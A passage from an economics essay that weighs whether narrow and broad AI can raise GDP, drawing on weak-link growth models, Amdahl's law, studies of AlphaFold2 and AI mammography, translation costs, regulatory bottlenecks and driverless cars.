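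Jones and Tonetti estimated how much of US productivity growth since 1950 would have disappeared, under different values of σ, if machines had kept improving but had never taken on new tasks. They found that at least 57 percent would have disappeared if σ is 0.1, 87 percent if it is 0.3 and 134 percent if it is 0.5. Productivity would have fallen in the last case because the model implies that the part of productivity growth unrelated to machines was −0.9 percent a year or lower. That is hard to believe, and counts slightly in favour of a lower σ. But it could also mean that Jones and Tonetti overestimate how fast automation happened, since they measured it by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines were doing in each decade.

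A single value of σ may also not be enough, because some pairs of tasks replace each other much more easily than others, and σ can change as AI improves. Suppose accountants and builders both need desk work and physical work, in different proportions. If desk work becomes cheap, customers may shift their spending towards accounting, so desk work seems to substitute easily for physical work. But even accountants need someone to maintain the office, and once desk work is nearly free, that physical work limits output. A σ estimated from small changes in the past could therefore be too high for a very large change.

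Most of this uncertainty about σ matters little for narrow AI. With σ anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, limitless software adds less than 5 percent to output if nothing else changes. Even at 0.9, making software a thousand times more abundant would add about 10 percent, and that gain would probably take many years. The choice of σ matters far more when AI takes over a third or a half of the economy's tasks.

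### Can firms get around the weak links?

When an input suddenly becomes cheap, a firm can over time redesign its products and processes to use more of it and less of the expensive inputs. Substitution should therefore be easier in the long run than in the short run.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, find signs that this is happening with AI. In their model, a firm can hand AI a whole chain of neighbouring steps, including some that a person would do better. Suppose a person has to check the work each time AI hands it over. Three AI steps in a row need only one check, but three AI steps separated by human steps need three. Two industries with the same number of steps suited to AI could therefore gain very different amounts. The paper's data are consistent with the model, since AI is more likely to perform a step when it also performs the neighbouring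 ones.

Jones accepts that firms reorganise but thinks it takes decades. In the San Francisco talk, he gives the examples of electricity and computers, whose benefits came only after firms developed new factory designs and new ways of organising a business. This delay helps explain why he expects AI to change things profoundly over 25 years but not necessarily over five.

Invention can also remove a weak link. Coey objects that in Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at every task together, when in practice inventors have strong incentives to work on whatever is holding production back. Batteries support this objection, but they also show that removing a bottleneck can take decades. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, lithium-ion batteries largely removed the one that had prevented mass production of electric cars. But the technology dates from 1973, and the Toyota Prius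 of 1997 still ran mainly on petrol, with an older type of battery in support. Acemoglu and colleagues predict that productivity will take off rapidly if the lagging industries ever catch up, though they call this prediction strong and "perhaps even rash", as quoted in Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns*.

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which data from tasks that machines already do helps automate others. In their model, even when machines eventually take over every task, each halving of the share left to people always takes longer than the one before. Yet growth still becomes explosive despite this slowdown if the economy can also keep accumulating capital.

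### Coey's other criticisms

Coey also questions the assumption that either a person or a machine does each task alone. People often use AI to do their own tasks better. If limitless software adds 0.9 percent to output, and AI also makes people 10 percent more productive at all the remaining tasks, the total gain is about 11 percent.

Jones and Tonetti would describe the same situation differently. In their model, a computer never makes a worker better at a task that the worker does alone. It does some tasks itself, which makes the worker's other tasks more valuable. A doctor with an AI assistant would therefore count as doing fewer tasks, not as doing them better. That may be fair when AI writes the doctor's notes, but it fits less well when AI suggests a diagnosis the doctor would have missed. In either case, an AI that helps with nearly all the remaining work is no longer narrow, so this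 criticism is about how broad the AI is.

Coey also suggests treating AI agents as digital workers, a third input alongside people and ordinary machines, whose numbers could grow as fast as companies invest in them. This would relieve the main constraint in the model, the slow growth of human labour, but only for tasks that digital workers can perform. If they can write code but can't wire a house, billions of them would run into the same limit as unlimited software.

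The remaining criticisms concern research. Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that speeds up its own development. It also uses figures from earlier studies for how much extra research spending helps and how much harder ideas become to find as they accumulate. Coey thinks AI could improve both by helping scientists combine existing work and choose better experiments. Jones and Tonetti's draft from later the same month keeps these assumptions. It comes closest to answering the criticisms in the simulation where machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have. Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

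### What if the weak links are no longer human?

In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor mostly accepts Jones and Tonetti's model but rejects their expectations about AI. Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link, and predicts that by about 2030 robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person. According to the post, this wouldn't happen until the 2040s or later in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, and the difference in timing probably explains nearly all of the disagreement about growth.

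This is probably right about the source of the disagreement, but it goes too far in dismissing σ. The weak-link formula doesn't require the remaining tasks to be human ones. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be among the limits after 2030, and if σ is below 1, scarce energy would hold back output just as scarce labour does. But the energy limit could rise much faster, because an economy with capable robots could build power stations quickly, while Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at their tasks by only 0.5 percent a year.

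## What happened when AI surpassed people at one step

The weak-link formula has an older relative in computing. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors speeds up only the parts of a program that can run side by side, so the other parts soon set the pace. If a step takes a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of:

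1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

When the step becomes instantaneous, p/s falls to zero and the factor is 1/(1−p). Engineers call this Amdahl's law. It is the weak-link formula with σ = 0.5, except that it uses shares of time instead of shares of spending.

Suppose a drug programme lasts ten years, and working out the shape of the protein the drug should attach to takes six months of that. Eliminating this step, which takes 5 percent of the time, makes the programme 1/0.95 times as fast, a gain of about 5 percent. The drug arrives after nine and a half years, and no further improvement in that step can make it arrive sooner.

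However, the law applies only to time saved. If knowing the protein's shape more often raised the share of drug programmes that succeed from one in ten to one in eight, the same research effort would yield 25 percent more drugs, even if none arrived sooner. The law also assumes a fixed amount of work, but people often do more of something once it becomes quick.

### AlphaFold

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied what happened when AI learned to do almost exactly this step. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional structure, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one structure by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. Since the 1970s, researchers had published about 130,000 structures, covering less than 0.1 percent of known proteins.

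Every two years, teams compete to predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released. The organisers score predictions out of 100 and treat a score of 90 as equal to an experimental result. Until 2016 the winners rarely averaged more than 40. The first version of AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 averaged nearly 90 in 2020. In July 2021 Google DeepMind put 365,000 predicted structures online for free, including those of almost all human proteins. A year later the total passed 200 million.

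At $100,000 each, experiments to determine the 200 million protein structures that AlphaFold2 predicted would have cost $20 trillion, or about two-thirds of US GDP. Nobody would have paid that. Researchers were solving about 8,500 distinct structures a year, which would cost about $850 million at the same price. Even if AlphaFold2 had made all those experiments unnecessary, the direct saving would have been too small to notice in GDP. Its economic value therefore depends almost entirely on what other people do with the predictions.

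Hill and Stein found no decline in the number of new experimental structures after the release. They counted 61,638 from 2017 to early 2024, leaving out duplicates and Covid-19 proteins. More than 60 percent of the latest structures used data collected after July 2021, so scientists weren't just finishing old projects. *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science* also kept publishing such work at about the same rate.

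There are good scientific reasons to keep experimenting. In a comparison of about 100 structures that Hill and Stein cite, roughly 10 percent of the amino acids that AlphaFold2 placed with very high confidence were in the wrong position. AlphaFold2 also tends to predict a protein's default shape, while a drug designer may need its shape with a particular molecule attached. Another possible explanation is that experts prefer to keep doing the work they trained for. Hill and Stein don't rule this out, but they think the continued interest from top journals is evidence against it.

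AlphaFold2 changed how researchers work out protein structures from experiments. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and reconstruct its structure from the resulting pattern. This is easier when they can start from the solved structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold2's release, researchers used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without a similar solved structure than for those with one. By early 2024 the gap was less than 10 points, and AlphaFold2 had supplied the starting structure in more than half of the cases where no similar solved structure existed. Researchers still had to grow the crystals and collect the data, which may be why the total number of structures hardly changed.

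### Did the predictions help other research?

Hill and Stein compared two groups within a database of about 547,000 proteins. About 8 percent already had an experimental structure, so a prediction added little. The rest gained a predicted structure almost at once. If missing structures had been holding back research, the number of papers about the second group should have grown faster than the number about the first after the release. They compared growth rates rather than numbers of papers because the first group started with at least nine times as many papers per protein. They also left out papers that only reported a structure.

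Research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 percent overall relative to research on the solved ones, and the increase reached 35 to 40 percent by 2024. When Hill and Stein also counted a protein as solved if a moderately similar protein had been solved, the overall increase was 7 to 17 percent.

The biochemist Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that a protein on zebrafish eggs was essential for fertilisation but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold2 revealed the structure of a sperm protein that nobody had linked to reproduction. This led Pauli's team to propose that the sperm protein joins with two others to recognise the egg, and they then tested the idea experimentally.

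The increase is probably real, but it is only relative, and its size is uncertain. In Hill and Stein's March draft, recorded papers fell by about 40 percent for solved proteins and 26 percent for unsolved ones, at least partly because curators take time to add new papers. If curators caught up sooner on the less-studied proteins, that could explain some of the difference. In that draft, attention was also already shifting towards unsolved proteins before AlphaFold2. This shift mostly disappears in the April version, which uses a different sample and definitions.

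Citations give another reason to doubt that AlphaFold2 caused the whole increase. A 35 percent increase would mean that about a quarter of the 2024 papers on previously unsolved proteins exist because of AlphaFold2. But only about 2 percent of all protein papers that year cited it, though the rate was about 50 percent higher for unsolved proteins than for solved ones. Either most scientists who benefit from AlphaFold2 don't cite it, which Hill and Stein suggest is possible, or something else contributed to the increase.

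### No clear rise in drug testing

An early step in finding a drug is to test whether small molecules bind to a chosen protein. Hill and Stein found no statistically significant increase in these tests on proteins whose structures were unsolved before AlphaFold2 predicted them. They suggest that scientists first need to learn what these proteins do and whether they matter in disease, information that AlphaFold2 did not provide.

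The data can't confirm that explanation, though it fits the weak-link argument well. The March draft's central estimate is a 21 percent increase in drug tests, almost the same as its 23 percent estimate for basic research. But the drug-test estimate is much less precise, with a 95 percent range from a 5 percent fall to a 53 percent rise. Only about 1 percent of the proteins had any recorded drug tests, and pharmaceutical companies never publish many of theirs. So the study doesn't show that drug testing failed to respond.

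The data also end in 2024, three years after AlphaFold2's release. A new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, and the first three to six are spent on work before human trials, so even a very successful use of AlphaFold2 would not yet have produced an approved drug.

### Other studies of AlphaFold2

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, a report for the Innovation Growth Lab, found more signs of practical use. They compared work that built on AlphaFold2 with other structural biology:

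| Outcome | Difference for work linked to AlphaFold2 |
|---|---|
| Experimental structures submitted | 45 to 49% more |
| Papers published per researcher | 2.5% more |
| Chance that a patent cites the work | 23 to 34% higher |
| Chance that a clinical article cites a paper | About twice as high |

The last result holds for papers but not for researchers, who were no more likely to have clinical articles cite their work after they began using AlphaFold2. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they can't establish cause and effect, because more productive scientists may adopt new tools sooner. Citations are also a weak sign of practical use, because a patent can cite a paper as background. Even so, the patent figures are a reason not to treat Hill and Stein's drug-testing result as settled.

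Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, disagree more directly with Hill and Stein about the experiments. They compared proteins by how much of the structure AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence. For proteins whose entire structure it predicts with high confidence, the number of experimental structures rose by 41 percent, and the number of follow-up structures of already solved proteins rose by 64 percent. The number of first structures did not increase.

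Both studies could be right if laboratories switched from badly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones without changing their total output. But then AlphaFold2's average confidence score for the proteins they chose should have risen, and Hill and Stein found that it fell slightly. The disagreement is unresolved. If Mohnen and Gans are right, AI made experimenters more productive, mostly on proteins that scientists already knew something about.

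### Reading mammograms

Breast cancer screening offers better evidence, because researchers have tested AI in a large randomised trial. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that assigned 105,934 women either to this system or to one with AI. The AI gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

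| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The drop in cancers between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the method cut reading work by 44 percent and that many Swedish regions have already started using it. Hospitals mostly need to connect the software to their existing computer systems.

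This is about as good a result as we could expect from narrow AI, since quality improved with less work. But at least one radiologist still read every scan, so the AI could never have cut readings by much more than half, and it has already achieved most of that reduction. A more accurate AI might find more cancers, but it would save little more of the radiologists' time unless hospitals let it clear some scans alone.

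The time saved is also small in economic terms. There were 48,000 fewer readings in the trial, across roughly 53,000 women. If a reading takes one minute, that saved about 800 hours, less than half a year of one radiologist's work. Staff still had to invite the women, take the images and follow up suspicious results. Gommers hopes radiologists can use the saved time for other clinical tasks and shorten waiting times, according to AJMC, a medical publisher.

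Earlier software for the same step did much worse. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that American clinics used computer-aided detection on about 74 percent of mammograms by 2010. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid extra for it. A study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics using the software did 20 percent more biopsies without finding more cancers. So AI that surpasses people on a benchmark may not bring even the limited gain that Amdahl's law allows.

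### Why demand for radiologists kept rising

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez) reports that the number of active US radiologists has since grown by about 10 percent. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year, and in May 2026 there were 7,469 open job postings. Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis.

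Reading images took only 36 percent of radiologists' time in a 2012 study of three hospitals, which Works in Progress cites. They spent the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and carrying out procedures. By Amdahl's law, instant reading would let a radiologist handle at most 1.56 times as many patients. The limit may be higher for many radiologists. A reader of the article points out that the 36 percent is an average that counts meals as working time and includes teaching and hands-on procedures, which not all radiologists do. If reading took 60 percent of a radiologist's day, the limit would be 2.5 times as many patients.

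AI has probably not come close to either limit. Most models look for a single condition in a single type of scan, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a normal day's work. By one estimate, only 48 percent of American radiologists used AI in 2024. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can even slow radiologists down because they have to check every finding it flags.

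Some people think the main obstacle to replacing radiologists is no longer technical. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes Mitchell Katz, head of New York City's public hospitals, saying that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", but rejects his claim. Payment rules still require a doctor to make the final reading, so we can't tell from the job market who is right.

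More radiologists and higher pay are also consistent with AI having raised output, because people may want much more of a service when it becomes quicker. In the early 2000s hospitals replaced film with digital images, and at Vancouver General Hospital radiologists' productivity rose by 27 percent for X-rays and 98 percent for CT scans within a year. No radiologists lost their jobs. The number of scans per insured American rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, partly because doctors order more scans when the results come back sooner.

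This example fits poorly with the claim that narrow AI may add little to GDP. Slow reporting had limited the use of scans, so speeding up that step helped raise the output of the whole service. Scanners were also getting faster, so digital images account for only part of the increase.

A similar boom today would need more people to take the scans. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, report that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 radiologic technologists, who perform X-rays and CT scans, roughly 600 fewer than they would expect in a labour market of its size. Employers there made only about one hire for every four job postings over the past year. Both run training programmes for such jobs, so they have an interest in stressing the shortage, but the figures come from a labour-market data firm.

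### Translation and the cost of checking

Machine translation is almost free and takes seconds, so the main cost is dealing with its mistakes. Infante's *When will AI transform the economy* uses the invented example of a firm that translates non-fiction books. A human translator charges $60 an hour and takes 300 hours to translate a 5,000-sentence book, for a total of $18,000. Checking a machine translation against the original takes 100 hours and costs $6,000, even if the translation has no mistakes. The firm then has to retranslate any wrong sentences. If it publishes without checking, each wrong sentence costs it $50 in lost future business.

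A simplified version of the calculation assumes that redoing a sentence costs as much as translating it from scratch:

| Sentences the AI gets right | Cost with a human checker | Cost if published unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $18,600 | $175,000 |
| 50% | $15,000 | $125,000 |
| 90% | $7,800 | $25,000 |
| 95% | $6,900 | $12,500 |
| 99% | $6,180 | $2,500 |
| 99.9% | $6,018 | $250 |

At 30 percent accuracy, the firm would do better to ignore the AI. Between 30 and about 97 percent, using a human checker is cheapest, and the savings grow steadily but never exceed two-thirds. Above 97 percent, the firm saves more by not checking, and the cost soon falls towards zero. Raising accuracy from 90 to 95 percent saves the firm $900 per book, while raising it from 95 to 99 percent saves another $4,400.

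The switching point depends on how much mistakes cost. If each mistake costs $50, the firm can stop checking once the AI makes fewer than one mistake in about 39 sentences. If each costs $5,000, as it might in instructions for a medicine, the AI would have to make fewer than one mistake in about 4,200 sentences before the firm could stop. Two firms using the same AI could therefore gain very different amounts.

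The effect on translators depends on demand. At 99 percent accuracy, a translator earns $6,180 for checking a book instead of $18,000, and so needs almost three times as many books to earn the same income. Infante points out that cheaper translation could create that much extra demand, but that firms need no translators once they stop checking, however many books they publish. Employment could therefore rise for years and then collapse.

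Infante's example assumes that human checkers catch every mistake, which is too optimistic. In a 2004 experiment that Works in Progress describes, breast-screening specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a group without the prompts found 68 percent. Many seem to have assumed that a scan without a prompt was clear. If translators trust a good machine in the same way, checking is worth less than it costs, and firms should either stop checking sooner or find a better way to check.

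### What would raise the limits

Amdahl's law gives a rough limit for each case if the work that people still do stays the same:

| Step that AI takes over | Share of the work | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a protein's structure in a ten-year drug programme | 5% | 1.05 times |
| Reading images in a radiologist's working day | 36% | 1.6 times |
| Second reading of each mammogram | 50% | 2 times |
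| Translating a book that a person still checks | 67% | 3 times |

The rows differ in scope. The first covers a whole drug programme, while the last covers only translation and leaves out editing, printing and selling the book. The limit for the publisher as a whole would be much lower than three times.

AlphaFold2's benefits could grow the most over time. Scientists are already studying proteins whose structures were unknown before it, and some may become drug targets. Better structure prediction would save little more time, though predicting how a protein's shape changes when a drug attaches could still improve the choice of drugs. A bigger speed-up would require AI to take over other steps. If AI eliminated all the work before human trials, a ten-year programme that spends three years on that work would take seven years, making it 43 percent faster.

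In translation, a more reliable AI could be enough, because it would remove the need for a checker. Mammography would need both a reliable AI and a change in how hospitals use it. If AI alone cleared the 80 percent of scans with the lowest risk, and radiologists read the rest as they did in the trial, they would do about 83 percent fewer readings instead of 44 percent fewer. The trial didn't test whether that would be safe.

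General radiology probably depends most on reorganisation. Delaware Public Media's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) reports on new "AI-native" practices that claim to make radiologists more efficient and, in some cases, improve diagnosis. If they succeed, patients will get their results sooner, but a hospital short of technologists still won't be able to scan many more patients.

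## Rules, approvals and slow reorganisation

A hospital that wanted AI to clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist would first need permission from regulators and insurers. It would then have to settle who is responsible for a missed cancer, retrain its staff and change their schedules. Until it did all this, a more accurate AI would save it very little. Some writers expect such delays, more than any limit on what AI can do, to keep GDP close to its usual trend for years.

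### Yudkowsky's vaccine example

When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated how AI would affect GDP, Yudkowsky's main example was vaccines. He said researchers can already design a vaccine in a day but then spend years getting permission to sell it. An AI that designed the vaccine in an hour would shorten the whole process by only 23 hours.

Yudkowsky thought much of the economy works this way. He said regulation accounts for most of the cost of aircraft and medical technology, and that building houses is more or less illegal. Governments could already raise output enormously by opening their borders and allowing more construction. They choose not to, so he doubted that a shortage of cleverness was holding the economy back. Flawless machine translation, for example, would leave every visa rule and most trade barriers in place.

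On this view, small improvements have no effect on the economy, and only ideas clever enough to get round the rules succeed. Yudkowsky contrasted e-gold, an early digital currency that the US authorities shut down, with Bitcoin, which had no company behind it to prosecute. He therefore expected AI to make money in lightly regulated businesses, such as coding assistants and virtual companions, while construction and medicine carried on as before.

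Some of the delay in the vaccine example is paperwork, but much of it is spent finding out whether the vaccine works, which means giving it to thousands of people and waiting to see who falls ill. The first Covid vaccines went from design to authorisation in about eleven months because governments cut the paperwork and ran steps in parallel, but they still had to wait for the trials. Normal Tech's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote talk by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, similarly argues that the hard part of curing cancer is clinical trials, which often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years, and which no amount of computing in a laboratory can replace.

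Aircraft are similar. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, lists the work that remains after AI has designed a better plane: building prototypes, running thousands of hours of physical tests, convincing regulators, setting up supply chains and production lines, retraining pilots and replacing fleets worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Only one of those steps is regulatory. Duraisamy guesses that AI could help with perhaps 30 percent of what holds aviation back, so by Amdahl's law even perfect AI would make progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

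Whether the remaining delay is legal or physical makes little difference to the size of AI's effect, but it does affect what could remove the delay. In the post *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, the economist Tyler Cowen imagines AI producing ten times as many good ideas for drugs. The number of new drugs would then depend on how fast the US Food and Drug Administration approved them. A government can repeal a rule in a day if it wants to, but it would still take time to see whether a drug prevents heart attacks.

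### Dourado's four industries

Eli Dourado's 2023 essay *Heretical thoughts on AI* reaches a similar conclusion from the record of computers. US productivity grew quickly from 1995 to 2005 but has otherwise been disappointing since the 1980s, even though computers, the internet and smartphones changed how almost everyone works. Dourado argues that these technologies didn't affect the main obstacles in the biggest industries. He goes through four of these industries and asks whether AI would do any better.

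Housing costs in large cities depend mainly on land-use policy, which local politics decides. Despite the internet, estate agents still took nearly 6 percent of the price of most American homes in 2023. In energy, anyone who wants to build a solar farm, a pipeline or a transmission line on federal land faces years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits. In transport, Dourado points out that the Biden administration opposed cutting freight train crews by even one person, and that supersonic flight over the United States had been illegal for 50 years.

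He thinks AI could help health care most by making it cheaper to bring drugs to market. A pill that replaces an operation clearly raises productivity. But the cost of clinical trials has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, and he blames most of the increase on dysfunction in the industry.

Dourado expects AI to transform the media, where nobody needs a permit to publish. But the media make up only about 2 percent of world GDP, and people may already have all the content they want. He grew up with two television channels and guesses that he now has a million times as much to watch and read. Another millionfold increase might not change his life at all. As a teenager in 1998, he tried online video, got about one frame per second and decided it would never work. He was wrong about the technology, but maintains that he would have been right to predict that it would never add much to economic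 growth.

This argument is weakest where it moves from computers to AI. Unlike a database, which could store a planning application, AI can write one, answer the objections and check the result against the local code. Much of the delay Dourado describes is time people spend reading and writing documents. But opponents can use the same tools. One commenter on Dourado's essay suggested using language models to mass-produce letters in support of new housing, then conceded that this could become an arms race. Narayanan reports that AI has already made it much easier to file lawsuits, which creates more work for lawyers. So AI could make each document faster to produce without shortening the dispute.

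Another commenter argued that planning rules matter when an economy grows by 2 or 3 percent a year but probably wouldn't at 20 or 30 percent. That may be true, but AI would first have to produce such growth somewhere else, and Dourado doubts it will.

### Shulman's reply, industry by industry

In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Shulman went through the official breakdown of US GDP and found many industries where the rules already allow AI. The table lists the main ones. Except for manufacturing, each percentage is his dollar figure divided by US GDP at the time, about $22 trillion.

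| Industry | Size in 2021, according to Shulman | Share of GDP | What AI could do under existing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Trillions of dollars | 10% | Run robotic factories |
| Restaurants, grocers and hotels | About $1 trillion | 4.5% | Take orders, track stock |
| Finance | Over $1 trillion | At least 4.5% | Sales and management |
| Software | Almost $0.5 trillion | 2% | Nearly everything |
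| Warehouses and logistics | Hundreds of billions | 1 to 2% | Pick and move goods |
| Driving | Hundreds of billions | 1 to 2% | Drive, once it is about as safe as people |

Shulman saw technology and cost as the limit in most of these industries. Tesla gave up its plan for a more fully automated factory because the robots couldn't do enough of the tasks cheaply, and Amazon needed better robotics software for its warehouses. Manufacturers can also build new plants wherever the government is friendliest.

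He also saw possible gains in regulated industries. A doctor or lawyer could mechanically pass on a machine's advice under their own licence and serve many more people. A builder could more efficiently put up the houses that the rules allow.

Yudkowsky objected that this listed endless reasons for optimism without saying how much to allow for things going wrong. He also argued that, regulation aside, Amazon couldn't ship ten times as much just because its warehouse costs fell tenfold. Shulman answered that Amazon's sales had grown faster than its logistics costs had fallen, and that it still had a lot of market share to take. This is a good answer for Amazon but a weaker one for the whole economy, because sales that Amazon takes from other shops add little to GDP.

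Shulman's best reply was that past growth figures already reflect the normal rate of foolish rules and botched projects, so a forecast based on how much earlier technologies added to growth does too. If AI is far more powerful than those technologies, it should still add far more after the usual losses to such mistakes.

### Would one willing country be enough?

Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that people can build and improve factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines without much interference. He said some governments would refuse to allow them, but the whole world probably would not. His forecast also doesn't require most firms to adopt AI. Google was already about 1 percent of the US economy, and he imagined it and its peers growing to 10 or 20 percent.

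Yudkowsky replied that rich countries tend to make the same mistakes at the same time, such as all rejecting open borders. He later told Shulman, who had argued similarly, that this reasoning would have led people in early 2020 to expect some permissive country to build vaccine factories before approval, sell doses to anyone willing to pay and so prove that the vaccines worked.

Something a little like this happened in August 2020, when Russia approved a Covid vaccine before large trials, though rich countries kept to their own timetables. Shulman added that the pharmaceutical industry is in the most heavily regulated tenth of the economy, and that approval during the pandemic was still faster than ever before. He had won a bet on that, but lost another that the United States would control the pandemic.

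The Covid case therefore supports Yudkowsky's view of medicine, where buyers want their own regulator's approval. It is weaker evidence about solar panels or robots, which one country can make and the rest can import.

### How much of GDP is on each list?

Housing made up 15.8 percent of US GDP in the second quarter of 2026, according to Eye on Housing's *Housing's Share of GDP Moves Lower in the Second Quarter* (2026). Health care, education and social assistance together made up 8.7 percent in the same quarter, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Value Added by Industry* (2026). Yudkowsky's examples of housing, medicine and aircraft therefore cover about a quarter of the economy. Energy and transport add very roughly 6 percent, which brings Dourado's list to about 30 percent.

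The industries in Shulman's table also add up to about a quarter of GDP. Manufacturing was 10.2 percent in early 2021, according to FRED, and his other industries add about 14 percent. Driving is on both his list and Dourado's, where it is part of transport. Close to half of GDP is on neither list, including government, wholesale trade and most professional services.

These totals are rough, partly because the figures cover different things. Most of the housing figure is rent, including the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, so only a small part of it is construction that AI could make cheaper. The health figure leaves out drugs and equipment that hospitals buy from other industries. Using total health spending, which is closer to 18 percent of GDP, would raise Dourado's share to around 40 percent.

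Even so, neither list is enough to prove its author's case. If AI halved costs in every industry in Shulman's table, the cost-share formula gives a GDP gain of about 12 percent. This is a large gain, and regulation of housing and medicine would not prevent it. But Shulman said that AI could more than double GDP. Even if everything in his table became free and the workers and machines that produced it moved elsewhere, the weak-link formula gives a gain of only 51 percent with σ = 0.3 and 78 percent with σ = 0.5. To double GDP, AI would also have to transform the industries he left out or the regulated ones, or create new activities.

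### Driverless cars in 2026

Driving is a good test because Yudkowsky and Christiano both made predictions about it. In 2021 Yudkowsky gave the example of a company whose AI could drive a car properly but would get approval to sell it only a few years after the same technology had ended the world. Christiano expected driverless cars to be common by then. Shulman thought regulators were keen to allow them once they were about as safe as human drivers, a standard he thought Waymo, Google's sister company, had not yet met.

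Waymo's driverless cars now give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026). The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers. The analysis is Waymo's own, but the difference is very large. The data can't show much about deaths, because American drivers would cause only about three over that distance.

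But permission has proved easy to lose. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026) reports that one of the two recalls had no fix yet.

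This record fits Shulman's account better than Yudkowsky's. Regulators did let the cars onto the streets, and California stepped in because the cars couldn't tell, as a human driver can, that they shouldn't steer around a police roadblock. But the case also shows that a good average can fail to protect a technology, because a regulator who sees a car do something no sober person would do may not care that it crashes less often.

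Driverless cars, too, still add little to GDP even where they are allowed. If a ride costs $20, half a million rides a week bring in about $520 million a year. That is less than 0.002 percent of US GDP, which was $31.9 trillion in early 2026 according to ALFRED's *Value Added by Gross Domestic Product* (2026). It is also a tiny part of the hundreds of billions in Shulman's table. Waymo still has to buy the cars, prepare each new city and staff its depots.

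### Why electric motors took decades to pay off

Factories needed no licence to replace steam with electricity, yet most of the benefit took about 40 years to arrive. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and belts and gears carried power from the shaft to each machine. Machines therefore had to stand close to the shaft, with those that needed the most power nearest the engine, regardless of the order of work.

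Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor. They gained little, because they kept everything else, including the shaft, the belts and the awkward layout. The large gains came from putting a small motor on each machine. A factory could then arrange its machines in the order that the product needed them, which made the assembly line practical. But this required new buildings and, Narayanan adds, new ways of training, hiring and firing workers, and new labour laws.

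The owner of a working steam factory had good reason to wait before rebuilding, because the old building still made money and nobody yet knew the best design for a new one. The 40 years therefore included time for old equipment to wear out and for experiments with new designs.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who worked as an AI researcher until 1993, expects AI to follow the same course. In his Overcoming Bias post *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, "GPT" is the economists' abbreviation for general purpose technology, one with uses throughout the economy. Steam, electricity and personal computers all took decades and needed reorganised processes and new equipment around them. Hanson counts four waves of enthusiasm for automation since 1900, each with a stock-market boom, and expects the present one to end in a bust like the others. He expects AI to take decades to noticeably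 change GDP growth or the share of people in work.

Andrew McAfee, a researcher on technology and business, thinks generative AI will be faster because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson answers that getting value from AI takes much more than that, and that many firms have found it hard. He also says he isn't following the technical details this time, because the big picture doesn't require them. This weakens his case, because three or four earlier technologies are a small sample, and only the details could show whether AI differs from them in a way that matters. For instance, an accounting firm doesn't need a new building to use AI, so at least that delay should be shorter in office work.

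### AI as normal technology

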